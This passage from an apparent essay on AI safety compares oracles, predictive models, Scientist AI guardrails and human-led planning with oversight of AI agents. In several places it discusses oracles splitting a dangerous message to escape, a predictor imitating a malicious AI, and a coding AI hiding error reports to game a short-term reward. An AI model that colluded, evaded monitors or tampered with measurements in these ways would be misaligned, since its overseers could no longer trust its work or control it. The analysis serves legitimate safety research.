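The automated scorer also needs an outcome to measure. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work, which is informative only if people test the treatment whenever an erasure happens. Similarly, if the lidar team asks whether a certain housing will survive a winter, it has to commit to building that housing and leaving it outdoors after an erasure, without seeing the oracle's answer. With 20 candidate housings and 100 erasures, each housing would get about five trials.

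For physical questions, the only drawback of the erasures is that they use up time, money and data. A glue cracks at the same temperature whether or not anyone has read a prediction about it, so a prediction that assumes nobody will read it is still right when someone does. Questions about strategy are different, because the oracle predicts what will happen if nobody acts on its answer. If it predicts that the team will run out of money by October, the team can use the warning to cut its spending and avoid that outcome. But the oracle can't forecast how the company will do with the oracle's help. The team can ask again after every decision, and the new answer will take that decision into account, but each answer still leaves out its own effects. This is a handicap when planning against a competitor who will react to what the team does.

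*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes a variant in which the erasures happen only in the imagined world that the system uses for planning. The team would no longer have to throw away real answers, but it would depend on the system's model of that world being accurate enough.

### Choosing from a short list

The low-bandwidth oracle can only pick from a list $L$ of permitted answers, which its designers have checked for anything that might lead to its release. People always read the answer, and the oracle is rewarded for what happens afterward. Armstrong and O'Rourke give a reward for asking which company's shares will do best over the next week:

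$$R(o)=\frac{|L|-r(o)}{|L|-1}$$

Here $|L|$ is the number of answers on the list and $r(o)$ is the rank of the chosen share at the end of the week. On a list of 20, the best share earns 1, the fifth best earns about 0.79 and the worst earns 0.

Looking up 20 share prices is easy, but to rank 20 lasers the team would have to test them all, which is the work it hoped to avoid. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest a comparison that takes less work for research projects. The funder backs the project the oracle picked and another chosen at random, then rewards the oracle according to how much better its choice did. People can judge this subjectively, so the oracle can help with questions that have no measurable answer. The lidar team would still have to develop a second laser to score the oracle's choice.

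A choice among 1,000 options conveys $\log_2 1000\approx 10$ bits, roughly enough to spell two letters. The team can't safely get more by splitting a question between several oracles. Suppose it trusts only messages of up to 5 bits but needs 10 bits to choose among 1,024 options, so it asks two oracles for half of the answer each. If it can't check and reward the first half before asking for the second, the oracles could each supply half of a dangerous message. Few engineering answers can be split into halves that someone can check separately.

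A ten-bit answer can still be valuable. If testing a laser costs \$10,000, an oracle that reliably picked the best of 1,000 designs would save almost \$10 million in tests. But the engineers have to write the list, so the oracle can only choose among ideas they have already had. And because they read its answer, they should avoid questions where naming an option makes it succeed. If the oracle names the investor most likely to fund the company, the team may pursue that investor much harder than the others, and that effort alone may make the prediction come true.

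Armstrong and O'Rourke deliberately assumed an arbitrarily intelligent oracle that wants to escape. A company using a weaker system, or one it had better reason to trust, could accept longer answers and would lose less. Safety requires these losses when the designers can assume almost nothing about the oracle's motives.

### Predicting what researchers would write

A counterfactual oracle can give answers of any length, so it could help with new ideas by predicting what people would come up with. The lidar team could ask what report its own engineers would write after six more months of work. After an erasure, the engineers would do the work and write the report, and the scorer would compare it with the prediction. When there was no erasure, the team could read the predicted report immediately and start from there. If the predictions were good, this would save months of work each time, but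 100 erasures would require 100 six-month projects done without the oracle's help.

*Conditioning Predictive Models* proposes using a language model already trained on existing text, which Hubinger and colleagues treat as a predictor of whatever its data collection would record. Users show it a researcher starting a project and ask for a record of the result a year later. To predict the result well, the model has to predict what the researcher would have done in between. This partly answers the objection that a predictor can't plan, since predicting good planners can produce the plans they would make, though only up to the level of what very capable people could do.

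The method becomes risky when users ask for something too impressive. Suppose they show the model the headline of a 2031 journal article announcing a \$50 lidar sensor, and ask for the rest. The model predicts the text from the most likely world in which that article exists, where an AI may have written it. If the model predicts what a malicious AI would write, the article could contain a design that serves that AI's purposes. The better the reasoning users ask for, the more likely the model is to predict an AI instead of a person. Hubinger and colleagues therefore restrict the method to predicting humans, who may have some technological help, and accept the extra work of writing prompts that make a human author likely.

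This restriction limits the model even on tasks that humans could do. A language model reasons better when it can split a problem into steps, but the best steps for a model may differ from those for a person. A model might do best by comparing 10,000 patents line by line, which no engineer would plan to do. *Conditioning Predictive Models* calls this a serious problem overall. Users could ask the model to predict a person who is dividing the work for an AI, but that would indicate to the model that the predicted world contains AIs.

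In early 2023, Hubinger and colleagues expected the method to be fairly easy to adopt because developers used the vast majority of their computation to train models to predict text, and later training seemed mostly to direct abilities the models already had. They warned that their safety measures would no longer apply if later training made a model stop being a predictor. Developers have since made more use of outcome rewards, so the assumption about later training now looks less secure.

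### Scientist AI

An AI that predicts what researchers would say will repeat their mistakes. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern machine learning, wants an oracle that estimates what is true instead. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes such a system, called *Scientist AI*. One part generates competing theories to explain the data, and another answers questions using all of those theories, weighting each by its probability. If a supplier's brochure says that a laser lasts ten years, the system should treat it as a fact that the supplier made this claim. It should treat the laser lasting ten years as one possible explanation of the claim, and the supplier's wish to sell lasers as another.

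The system would learn from a fixed dataset rather than from the consequences of its own answers, so it wouldn't need erasures or a six-month wait for each score. Users could still ask what would happen if nobody saw its answer.

For science, Bengio and colleagues describe a cycle. The system proposes theories and then experiments that would help to tell them apart, people run the experiments, and the results go into the data for the next round. The value of an experiment $e$ is its expected *information gain*, the amount by which its result $y$ should reduce uncertainty about the theory $T$:

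$$IG(e)=H(T)-\mathbb{E}_{y}\,[\,H(T\mid y, e)\,]$$

$H$ measures uncertainty in bits. Suppose a lidar prototype cracks in the cold, and the cause is equally likely to be the glue, the housing, the lens mount or the circuit board. $H$ is then 2 bits. A reliable test of the glue alone would give 0.81 bits on average, while a test that narrowed the four causes to two would give 1 bit, so the system would usually choose the second test. It learns how much information a test would give on average by repeatedly sampling a theory and simulating the test's outcome if that theory were true, which doesn't require a reward from a laboratory.

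Bengio and colleagues claim that this would make reinforcement learning agents unnecessary for scientific discovery and could dramatically speed up research. The argument is good for choosing the next test, but a project also needs steps that reveal nothing by themselves. The lidar team might spend a month building a cold chamber that makes every later test cheaper, and a system that ranked single experiments by information gain would never suggest it. Learning why prototypes crack also wouldn't by itself make the sensor cheap. The engineers could ask the system how likely the project is to succeed with and without the chamber, but only if they had already thought of building one.

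They could instead ask the system for a whole plan, which would make it most useful for long projects but is also one of the riskiest things to ask for. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that this might bring back some of the dangers of agents, even without a reward, because picking plans that are likely to reach a goal can resemble maximizing a reward. They would add checks on the answers.

More computation should bring the system's probabilities closer to the correct ones, given its data and starting assumptions. But the system can still miss a good theory that nobody has thought of. Bengio and colleagues compare the search to looking for all the world's mountains with only an altimeter. They would give the system every existing scientific theory to consider, which would at least stop it from overlooking what people already know. This is more reassuring if the cheap sensor needs only known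 physics than if it needs a new idea.

### What LawZero has shown so far

LawZero, the nonprofit that Bengio founded to build Scientist AI, published a mathematical safety argument in the summer of 2026. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, ask how likely training is to produce a predictor that would cause serious harm despite a filter on its answers. They group possible predictors by how well they fit the training objective and prove, under stated assumptions, that

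$$P(\text{dangerous predictor}) \le C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}$$

$R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training favors some over others, and $C_{\text{bad}}$ is the largest factor by which training could multiply such a share. For illustration, if the share were one in a billion and training could multiply it by 1,000, the chance of getting a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. Bengio and colleagues argue that the share is tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated false answers. They also argue that training should not favor the predictors that would give those answers, since it never rewards a predictor for what its answers cause.

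The argument is only as strong as these two estimates. The design is also unfinished, because it requires separating claims from facts and the paper lists what that step must achieve without giving a complete algorithm. The proof doesn't cover honest mistakes or deliberate misuse.

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the announcement of the paper, says there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety. Even if this is right, an oracle could still perform worse than an agent. A perfectly calibrated oracle can give a sensor design a 30 percent chance of working without improving the design, and a company choosing between an oracle and an agent will care about how many finished sensors it gets as well as whether the probabilities are correct. The filter also withholds answers that look too risky, which is sensible but will sometimes leave a user without help.

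LawZero expects a Scientist AI to speed up research in fields from medicine to climate change by suggesting hypotheses and reasoning about probabilities, but it has not yet published a test of this. One experimental paper on LawZero's research page tests whether existing language models from the Llama, Olmo and Qwen families can detect disturbances to their own internal activity. This matters for safety but provides little evidence of scientific usefulness. The best evidence comes from narrower systems. AI that predicts how proteins fold has helped biologists without acting in the world, as Bengio and colleagues note, but it answers only one well-defined kind of question.

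LawZero's first product will probably be a guardrail that companies can attach to existing models, not a research assistant. Patriquin (2026), in *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*, reported that this was LawZero's immediate goal, that it had about 40 staff, and that it had not settled on an eventual product. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, an admiring magazine article, says LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. A guardrail estimates whether another AI's proposed action would cause harm and blocks the action if the risk is too high. The other AI still does the project, so a successful guardrail would make agents safer without showing that an oracle can replace them.

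A guardrail would be expensive too. According to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*, Bengio said the guardrail must be at least as smart as the agent it monitors. He hoped to demonstrate the method first, then persuade donors, governments or AI companies to pay for training at the scale of the leading systems.

### Turning an oracle into an agent

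Someone could turn even a perfectly safe oracle into an agent by feeding its outputs and any new observations back into the next question, as Bengio and colleagues explain about their own. One of Soares's defenders described the same loop, in which a program keeps asking for the next step and carrying it out. Gwern's argument about speed gives companies a reason to build such a loop. Critics therefore see oracles as a useful stage on the way to safe agents, but not as a solution to the risk from AI.

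Drexler accepts much of this, and expects that dangerous superintelligent agents could emerge fairly easily, perhaps unavoidably, in a world of AI services. But he thinks people can also get very powerful capabilities from what he calls "open agencies", which are more transparent and manageable than a single agent. On the lidar project, one system might propose designs and another estimate their risks, while the engineers decided which to build. One reader also credited him with the idea of using strong, well-controlled systems to counter dangerous agents.

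This reply is effective against the claim that oracles are pointless because someone will misuse them. The same risk applies to almost any safe AI, since people who know how to build a safe agent can probably build a dangerous one by similar methods. The reply is less effective against the commercial objection, because a company may agree that the open arrangement is safer and still choose the automatic loop for its speed.

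The loop may at least be safer if it has a predictor inside it. The same reader of Drexler, who thinks people will inevitably turn oracles into agents, argued that an agent built around a predictor would be easier to align than other realistic designs, because the predictor has no strong goals of its own to overcome. The argument applies only if the prompts don't keep the model playing a single character for the whole task. A six-month project run by one persistent "chief engineer" character wouldn't meet that condition.

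LawZero itself is working on agents of this kind. In its design, auditable code, separate from the predictor, decides when to search or use a tool, and the predictor checks the risks. Bengio and colleagues say their safety result doesn't rule out using the predictor inside an agent but doesn't cover that agent's safety. A lidar company that built such an agent could rely on the result only for the predictor, and would need a separate argument that the code choosing what to do next is safe.

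## The case for leaving the long-range plan to humans

A person, rather than code or an AI, can choose what to do next. On the lidar project, this could be the chief engineer. She would choose a type of laser in January, assign pieces of the work to AI systems, judge the results, and change the plan when a supplier closed. The systems could be oracles, approval-directed agents or something less pure, provided none of them had to plan beyond its own piece. Under amplification, AI eventually takes over dividing the work and combining the results, but here a person keeps both tasks.

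### A human chief executive against an AI one

The best-developed case for this arrangement comes from the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over* (2022). They imagine a firm with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers competing against a firm run entirely by AI. They think the first firm might do about as well as the second, though most people who expect very capable AI would bet on the second.

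Barak and Edelman mainly address the fear that AI will take control of the world from humans. They argue that this would require more than a powerful AI with long-term goals. Such AIs would also have to be so much more useful than the alternatives that any company or country restricting itself to short-term AI would be at a severe disadvantage. Bounded designs would fail commercially only if the same were true, and Barak and Edelman don't think the evidence supports it.

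They call a goal short-term if people can evaluate the product on its own merits, as with a bridge design, a piece of software or a scientific paper. A bridge has to stand for decades, but engineers can test its stability before anyone builds it. A long-term goal, such as maximizing a company's value over ten years, needs a strategy that nobody can assess with confidence until someone has carried it out. Short-term AI can drive cars and trade shares, so the category covers much more than oracles. It doesn't have to be approval-directed either, since developers could reward it for measured results that arrive soon.

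Barak and Edelman distinguish two ways a company could use AI for strategy. An AI adviser might recommend selling a product at a loss and explain that this will increase market share. The company's leaders can understand the reason and later check whether the share went up. An AI chief executive would follow a strategy with no short explanation, like a chess program that sacrifices its queen because of millions of lines of play that no person could read. The strategy would succeed only if the company stuck to it, so the board would have to trust the AI blindly for years. Barak and Edelman doubt that boards would do this, or that such strategies work well outside games.

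### How far ahead intelligence helps

Barak and Edelman's main reason for leaving long-range plans to humans is that the real world is hard to predict. Weather forecasters with powerful computers easily beat simple rules of thumb for the next few days, but their advantage shrinks as they look further ahead, until the best available forecast is little more than the average for the time of year. Barak and Edelman expect that extra intelligence will also stop improving forecasts beyond some horizon in business and politics, where the outcome also depends on many people who are hard to predict.

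A simple model shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose that a forecaster's error about the lidar market starts at $e_0$ and doubles every month, and that the forecast is useless once the error reaches $E$. The forecast is then useful for

$$t=\log_2\frac{E}{e_0}\ \text{months}$$

If the chief engineer's starting error is one-eighth of $E$, she can see three months ahead. An AI whose starting error is 1,024 times smaller can see 13 months ahead, a gain of ten months, because $\log_2 1{,}024=10$. Both would still be guessing about most of a ten-year strategy.

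But in the same model, the AI can see to the end of a six-month project, while the engineer can see only halfway. A reply in the Alignment Forum discussion of *AI will change the world but won't take it over* makes the more general point that two forecasters of different ability do about equally well on easy, short-range questions and about equally badly on very distant ones. Extra intelligence helps most in between, where good predictions are possible but difficult. This fits Barak and Edelman's own view that AI will have a "sweet spot" at a not-too-long horizon. Their argument therefore supports human planning much better over ten years than over six months, and a lot of engineering work is on the six-month scale.

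Vanessa Kosoy, another critic in that discussion, thinks the argument misapplies chaos theory. In many chaotic systems, information about the starting point eventually disappears because the system keeps moving through the same limited range of states. Technology and wealth aren't confined this way on any timescale that matters here. They have grown for a long time, so someone planning to accumulate them can be right about the direction without predicting the details. Barak answered that a simple rule can capture the predictable part of a long-term trend, and that the rest is noise, to which complicated strategies are especially vulnerable. Kosoy replied that slow and fast processes affect one another, so a planner can start from the slow ones and work back to what to do now.

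Barak is probably right that the engineer can answer a question like whether cars will need more sensors in ten years about as well as any AI. Kosoy's argument is more persuasive about what to do with the answer. Even if the company knows that cheap lasers will matter, it still has to choose which patents to buy and which factory to build, and a better planner could improve each choice without predicting distant events.

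### Chief executives and mathematicians

Barak and Edelman also cite cognitive scores from Swedish army entrance tests. Men who became doctors averaged 7.4, those who became chief executives of firms with at least 250 employees averaged 6.7, and those who became members of parliament averaged 6.4. If processing information quickly were the key to leading a company, they argue, chief executives would come from the top 0.1 percent of scorers.

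This is weak evidence. A critic pointed out that running a company also takes experience and abilities that the tests don't measure, and that companies don't always choose the best person. Another commenter cited a study based on the same Swedish data, which found that higher-scoring executives ran larger firms and earned more, though the effect was modest. In Barak and Edelman's table, the average score rises from 5.8 in the smallest firms to 6.7 in the largest. Edelman agreed that the point about chief executives might be the weakest in the essay.

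They had also hoped that people might extract useful short-term parts from a long-term AI, and so get much of its ability without its goals. A human-led firm could then benefit from whatever its AI-led rival had learned. He conceded that this was more likely than not to be extremely hard. Without it, the human-led firm has to develop short-horizon systems that are good enough by themselves.

A reader of the original essay objected to classing science as short-term work. The mathematician Richard Hamilton outlined a way to prove the Poincaré conjecture, a famous problem about three-dimensional shapes, when it was not obvious that the outline would be useful, and Grigori Perelman eventually turned it into a proof. The reader added that the best software engineers also plan far ahead, because early decisions about a program's structure affect everything built on it. The objection weakens the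 division between leaders who plan and specialists who carry out the plans. But Hamilton was a person, so his example doesn't show that an AI has to do the long-term planning. It suggests that whoever does it needs to know the technical work very well, and that a human planner who only reads summaries from AI specialists might never think of an outline like Hamilton's.

### Whether the pieces stay short

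Another critic accepted that short, well-defined jobs would probably suit AI best, but doubted that companies could keep its goals short-term. Suppose a company rewards a coding AI for how its software performs in the first hour after release. The AI might learn to write software that hides error reports. If the company discovers this three months later and trains the AI not to do it, the AI could learn to leave the reports alone, or to hide them for longer than three months. In the second case, the company has extended the AI's objective horizon while trying to correct a short-term fault. The critic guessed that the chance of serious trouble from AIs tampering with measurements was 40 percent if developers kept using roughly the methods of the time.

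Edelman thought companies would notice some of the tampering and take it seriously, because an AI that deceives its employer hurts the employer first, as a dishonest employee would. The reply was that each company would have an incentive to remove the visible problem as cheaply as possible, and that training against the symptom is cheap. MONA's rules would forbid the late correction, but the company would then have to do without the information from those three months.

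Other readers disagreed about how long human-planned AI would remain attractive. One noted that people had often thought tasks such as proving theorems or writing competitive programs required a general, goal-directed mind, and that engineers had then built specialized systems to do them. Another replied that specialized systems were useful only because nobody yet knew how to build powerful agents, which would easily beat them. Commercial agents have since arrived without settling the matter, because many still depend on people to decide what they work on.

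Barak's claim was narrower than some readers had assumed. In a later discussion, he said he did not claim that companies could get the same economic benefits from tool AI alone, or that humans must always be in the loop. He thought agents would be built and would be useful. His point was that most of an AI's intelligence came from training it to predict text, with only a thin layer of further training to make it act. He therefore offers little support for giving up agents altogether. The part of his argument that supports bounded designs is his claim that a company can keep a human chief executive without losing much.

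### The time that review takes

A human planner also has to keep up with the work. Gwern's formula compared an agent whose steps people review with one that works unreviewed. A company deciding whether to use AI for a piece of work will also want to know how much faster a reviewed agent is than a person working alone. If the person needs $H$ hours, the agent needs $a$ hours and the review takes $r$ hours, the speedup is

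$$\frac{H}{a+r}$$

If a job takes a person 8 hours, an agent that does it in 1 hour, followed by a 1-hour review, gets it done four times as fast. An instant agent would get it done eight times as fast, and any further gain would have to come from a shorter review.

Running many agents at once doesn't remove the limit. If an engineer needs eight hours to do a piece of work herself and one hour to review it, she can review only eight pieces in eight hours, however many agents she runs.

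The limit gets lower when some of the work is bad. Suppose she has to redo every rejected piece from scratch, which takes her the full 8 hours. The average gain is then as follows:

| | No work rejected | A quarter rejected | Half rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent takes 1 hour | 4× | 2× | 1.3× |
| Agent is instant | 8× | 2.7× | 1.6× |

If the reviewer rejects half of the agent's work, making the agent more reliable helps far more than making it instant, so a human-led firm should care more about how often its AI is right than about how fast it is. A rival that skips review is not limited by a reviewer's pace, but it will have to deal with its bad work later, perhaps after building on it for months.

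Barak suggests keeping review short by asking for work that people can measure. An AI engineer would propose a change to a website and claim it will reduce the delay for users by a certain amount. Managers don't need to understand the code, because they can test the claim on some users. A critic compared this to asking people with no software experience to supervise the senior engineers building Amazon, when those engineers care only about looking good today. Measurement also works less well for decisions such as which programming language to use, because the drawbacks may not appear for years.

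### Mathematicians who steer

Several groups published evidence in 2026 about how people and AI agents share long projects. The agents were general-purpose commercial models, or systems built on them, and they often worked for hours without asking anyone to approve a step. None was built to be approval-directed. The cases therefore test how well people can supply the direction and judge the results, but not how much work a bounded agent would do in the same position.

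*AI co-mathematician* (Zheng, von Glehn et al., 2026) describes a system that Google built for research mathematicians. The user discusses a problem with a coordinating agent, which writes down a research question and a list of goals. No other work starts until the user has approved them. The coordinator then gives each goal to one or more other agents, which search the literature, write code and attempt proofs. AI reviewers must accept a report before the system marks it as finished. The user can step in at any time, and the system prompts the user for help when it gets stuck.

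The mathematician Marc Lackenby used the system to settle an open problem in group theory, the study of symmetry. The problem asks whether every finite group has a description in which removing any rule would make the group infinite. The system started one line of work to prove this and another to disprove it. It first produced a proof that it marked as wrong because an AI reviewer had found a gap. Lackenby read the proof anyway, thought the strategy was very clever, and realized from the reviewer's criticism that he knew how to fill the gap. The system wrote up the corrected proof, he generalized it, and a final AI review found two small errors for him to fix.

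This is a good example of a human-led project, though the AI did a good deal of medium-range planning. Lackenby chose the problem, and he later recognized which failed attempt at a proof was worth saving and rescued it. In between, an agent found some examples that suggested the original statement was false, and it was about to finish by reporting them. It changed direction when an AI reviewer noticed a method for proving the statement. Lackenby thought the system worked best when its user knew the area well.

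Another early user, Semon Rezchikov, got a useful lemma from the system. He also valued its help in quickly reaching a dead end in an approach he said he might otherwise have spent a week on. Other users found the system less effective, and its developers chose which cases to publish.

Zheng and colleagues describe what limited the results. When an agent met a difficulty nobody had planned for, it judged what to do far less well than a person would. Agents sometimes revised a flawed proof until the AI reviewers could no longer find the remaining flaw, and people found such proofs hard to check too. In other cases the agents and reviewers disagreed endlessly, and the reasoning got worse with each round. Checking was also slow. A system can write a 20-page attempted proof in minutes, but an expert may need days to verify it. If writing the proof would have taken the expert 20 days and checking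 it takes 4, even an instant system can't make her more than five times as fast.

They also explain why planning is hard to separate from execution in mathematics. Mathematicians often can't plan the steps in advance, because finding the right sequence of steps is the same as solving the problem. A human planner who wants to keep control of such a project has to return to it whenever a surprising result comes in, like the engineers who repeatedly queried an oracle. This takes up the planner's time and makes less use of the agents' ability to work alone for many hours, which is one of the system's attractions.

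The system was also tested without human help. Epoch AI, an organization that measures AI progress, gave it 48 very hard mathematics problems with definite answers, and it solved 23 of them (48 percent). The Gemini model inside it had solved 19 percent by itself. Much of the gain from organizing the work therefore didn't depend on a mathematician, at least for problems that someone else had already chosen and stated precisely. Later models have scored far higher, which suggests that human help is now worth more in choosing and framing problems than in solving them.

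### Research with no human planner

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested what happens when people supply only the question. They gave the central question of each of two unpublished AI papers to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. The agent had six days, \$3,000 for model calls, further credits for experiments, and web access. It had to design the research, carry it out and write a paper good enough for a leading conference. The original authors, who had spent months on the same questions, then graded the results as if reviewing them for a conference.

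The agents did all of the engineering without human help. Both papers were clear rejections, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had started with ideas close to the original authors', but they tested them on small or artificial datasets and dropped them when the tests failed. Both abandoned their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours and never fundamentally changed their approach afterward. They finished with more than half of the \$3,000 unspent, although they could see the balance and had been encouraged in their instructions to use it.

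More checking alone would not have fixed this. The agents sent their drafts to AI reviewers dozens of times. The reviewers never recommended acceptance, and they found many of the faults that the human authors found later. The project needed a new direction, but the agents didn't conclude that from the criticism. They added caveats to their existing results and carried on.

This supports leaving the long-range plan to people, at least with models of that generation. Lackenby also received a report that an AI reviewer had rejected, and his response to it was decisive. But Kirgis and colleagues did not run a version in which a researcher checked in once a day and redirected the agent, so their experiment can't show how much a human planner would have added. There were only two papers, and the graders knew an AI had written the submissions. A second run on one of the questions, using OpenAI's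 GPT-5.6 Sol with OpenAI's own agent software, failed in nearly all the same ways. The researchers plan to repeat the test with newer models. If those models learn to abandon a bad approach, this reason for keeping a human planner will weaken.

AI companies describe a similar division of labor in their own research. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had built an "automated research intern", which does well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People set the research priorities and direct the work. More than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the system completed successfully needed someone to intervene. That figure leaves out the failures, so the total demand on people's time is higher. In the same month, Anthropic reported that its model Claude, supervised by people, "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than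 1 percent in February. Anthropic's own models produced the ratings, and neither company's measure is independent. If the Anthropic trend is real, people are giving up parts of the medium-range plan quite quickly, even at a company that keeps them in charge of the whole.

### A company that doubled its output

The best evidence on review comes from ordinary software work. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a software company whose chief technology officer, in June 2025, gave engineers twelve months to double the number of *pull requests* they completed with the help of AI. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues normally review before it becomes part of the product. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

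The company reached its target in the tenth month. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. By then, the company labeled about 90 percent of pull requests as written by AI. Part of the increase came from factors that affected all developers. When the researchers compared developers with colleagues in the same month, their main estimate of the gain from using AI was 1.46-fold. Pull requests also got larger, so developers weren't just splitting the same work into more pieces.

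Human reviewers could not keep up. The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review. The share that got any human review fell from 89 to 68 percent, while the share that got an automated AI review rose from about 19 to about 84 percent. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39 to about 21 percent. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved roughly twice as many as before without comment.

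The company reduced $r$ in the speed limit by letting people check less. It is hard to say whether this was a mistake. Engineers didn't have to undo a larger share of changes, and AI-written changes were not followed by unusually many bug fixes. He et al. take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but point out that their measures miss many defects and can't show whether the program is getting harder to maintain. Much of the old human review may have been unnecessary, or the damage may take longer to appear than the study lasted. This company also gave its developers unlimited AI tools and had the most to gain from them, so others may see smaller benefits.

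Reviewers elsewhere report the same pressure. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), a survey of 239 developers, 77.8 percent said they had more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common in their projects. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organizations that work on AI. People other than the author reviewed about 80 percent of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI. The rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for pull requests that did show signs of AI, but the gap disappeared once the analysis controlled for who was contributing. For contributors the paper calls "fleet operators", the rate was below 30 percent. Their rate was already only about 50 percent before agents were in use, so AI can't explain all of the difference between them and other contributors.

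For a company that wants to keep the long-range plan in human hands, losing written comments may matter more than losing formal approvals, because planners learn what is possible partly by reviewing work. Lackenby saw how to complete his proof because he closely read a failed attempt and the criticism of it. A chief engineer who approves forty AI-written changes a month without comment may still catch a disastrous one, but she is less likely to notice that one of the failures contains the idea for a cheaper sensor.

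## How much is lost when the overseer must see why each step is good

An overseer who reads every proposal carefully will still reject good ones if she can't tell that they are good. In his 2023 post *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA*, Byrnes calls the resulting loss in performance "super high" and thinks it could make approval-based training useless for very capable AI. He assumes for the sake of argument that the training works exactly as intended, so the AI cares only about how its next step would look in an audit. Only the overseer's judgment then keeps the project moving toward its goal.

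The restriction applies to the steps the AI proposes, so the thinking behind them can stay hidden. In the arrangement Byrnes describes, the AI could brainstorm for five hours in a way nobody can follow and then propose sending a single email. The auditor has to see why the email is a good idea, but not how the AI came up with it. Developers could limit the hidden thinking too, but Byrnes doubts that an AI would get much done with only a little of it.

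### What a proposal doesn't show

Byrnes imagines an AI that is designing an airplane and proposes to email the bolt supplier to ask at what temperature the factory tempers its steel. This may be an excellent idea, but a boss who audits the proposal without having worked on the design can't tell unless she learns a great deal about this airplane, aerospace engineering and metallurgy. The AI proposes whatever would score highest, so her audit has to rank this email above 1,000 or 1,000,000 similar proposals that would achieve nothing, not just confirm that it is useful once someone points it out. Byrnes expects such a project to go much worse than if the boss had done all the work herself, unless each audit involves redoing a large part of the work.

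Steps taken to learn something are especially hard to judge. In another of Byrnes's examples, the lidar AI says it is unsure how to calculate the legal intensity limit for certain laser pulses, and asks to buy the official safety standard for \$225. The purchase is worthwhile only if the AI really is unsure. It may already know the answer and have proposed the purchase because it sounds responsible. The auditor can ask whether she would be unsure herself, but she and the AI know different things. The AI therefore learns to propose research that she thinks would clear up its confusion, whether or not it would. Wasting \$225 does little harm, but an unnecessary six-week prototype test could delay the whole project.

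Some good steps have reasons that no human can see. The standard example is Move 37, which AlphaGo played in its second game against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Byrnes quotes expert commentators on the program's style, who said that if they played such moves, "our teachers would slap our wrists". Byrnes thinks careful audits with AI help would let an approval-trained agent learn some such moves, but not all.

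An overseer could accept Move 37 without understanding it if she had good reason to trust someone else's judgment. A second Go program could give her that reason by accurately forecasting the results of thousands of games. MONA allows the overseer to rely on such forecasts, but a forecaster of six-month hardware projects would take years to build a comparable record. The overseer would then depend on that forecaster's honesty as well as its skill.

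Byrnes's estimate assumes brain-like AI that learns by reinforcement and keeps revising its model of the world. He wrote that he was still "pretty concerned" that all his complaints had good counterarguments and that he hadn't tried hard enough to find them.

The assumption matters most for his point about context. An overseer can't read months of experience stored in a brain-like system's weights, but a second language model can read the notes that the first made on the job. Developers could also check whether the lidar AI needs the safety standard by giving a copy the same records and rewarding it for answering the question correctly. If the copy can answer, the purchase is unnecessary. These checks would be less useful if developers built agents that kept changing their weights as they worked.

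### One good proposal in a thousand

A simple illustration with invented numbers shows how the loss depends on the quality of the ratings. Suppose the lidar AI thinks of $n$ possible next steps. Their true values follow a bell curve, and the unit of value is one standard deviation, a measure of how much the steps differ. The overseer's rating of each step is its true value plus a random error, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of that error. If the AI takes the step with the highest rating, the expected true value of that step is

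$$\frac{m_n}{\sqrt{1+\sigma^2}}$$

above average, where $m_n$ is the expected value of the best of the $n$ steps. For 1,000 steps $m_n$ is about 3.2, and for a million it is about 4.9.

| Size of rating errors | Chance of picking the better of two steps | Value of top-rated step out of 1,000 | Out of 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | 100% | 3.2 | 4.9 |
| Equal to the spread of true value | 75% | 2.3 | 3.4 |
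| Three times the spread | 60% | 1.0 | 1.5 |

An overseer in the bottom row loses more than two-thirds of the available gain. More proposals from the AI don't help her much, because choosing from a million with ratings this poor gains about as much as choosing from ten with perfect ratings. She still does better than chance, and the loss approaches 100 percent only if her ratings have almost nothing to do with the truth. Byrnes's suggestion that the penalty might be infinite could therefore be right only if the overseer can barely tell which steps are good, or if the project fails unless almost every step is excellent.

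For a company choosing between designs, the relevant comparison is with an unrestricted agent rather than with perfect ratings, because that agent also has to guess which steps are good. If the agent's errors were half the spread of true value, its chosen step would be worth about 2.9. Relying on an overseer whose errors equaled the spread would lose about a fifth of that gain. If neither the agent nor the overseer can tell which step is best, the company loses little by asking the overseer.

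The bolt email is a harder case, because one proposal is useful and the rest are worthless. To have about an even chance of being ranked first against a thousand lookalikes, the email must look better to the overseer than a typical lookalike by about 3.2 times the standard deviation of her errors. Against a million lookalikes, it must look better by 4.9 times. A thousandfold increase in lookalikes therefore raises the required advantage by only about half, so the number of alternatives matters less than how clearly the overseer can see the email's merit.

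The illustration assumes that the overseer's errors are random, so the table understates the harm they would do. Even random errors inflate the top rating. When they are three times the spread, the top-rated step gets a rating about 10 standard deviations above average, and error accounts for nine-tenths of that. An AI trained to score well would also learn which kinds of proposal she overrates and produce more of them.

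### An overseer inside the planning

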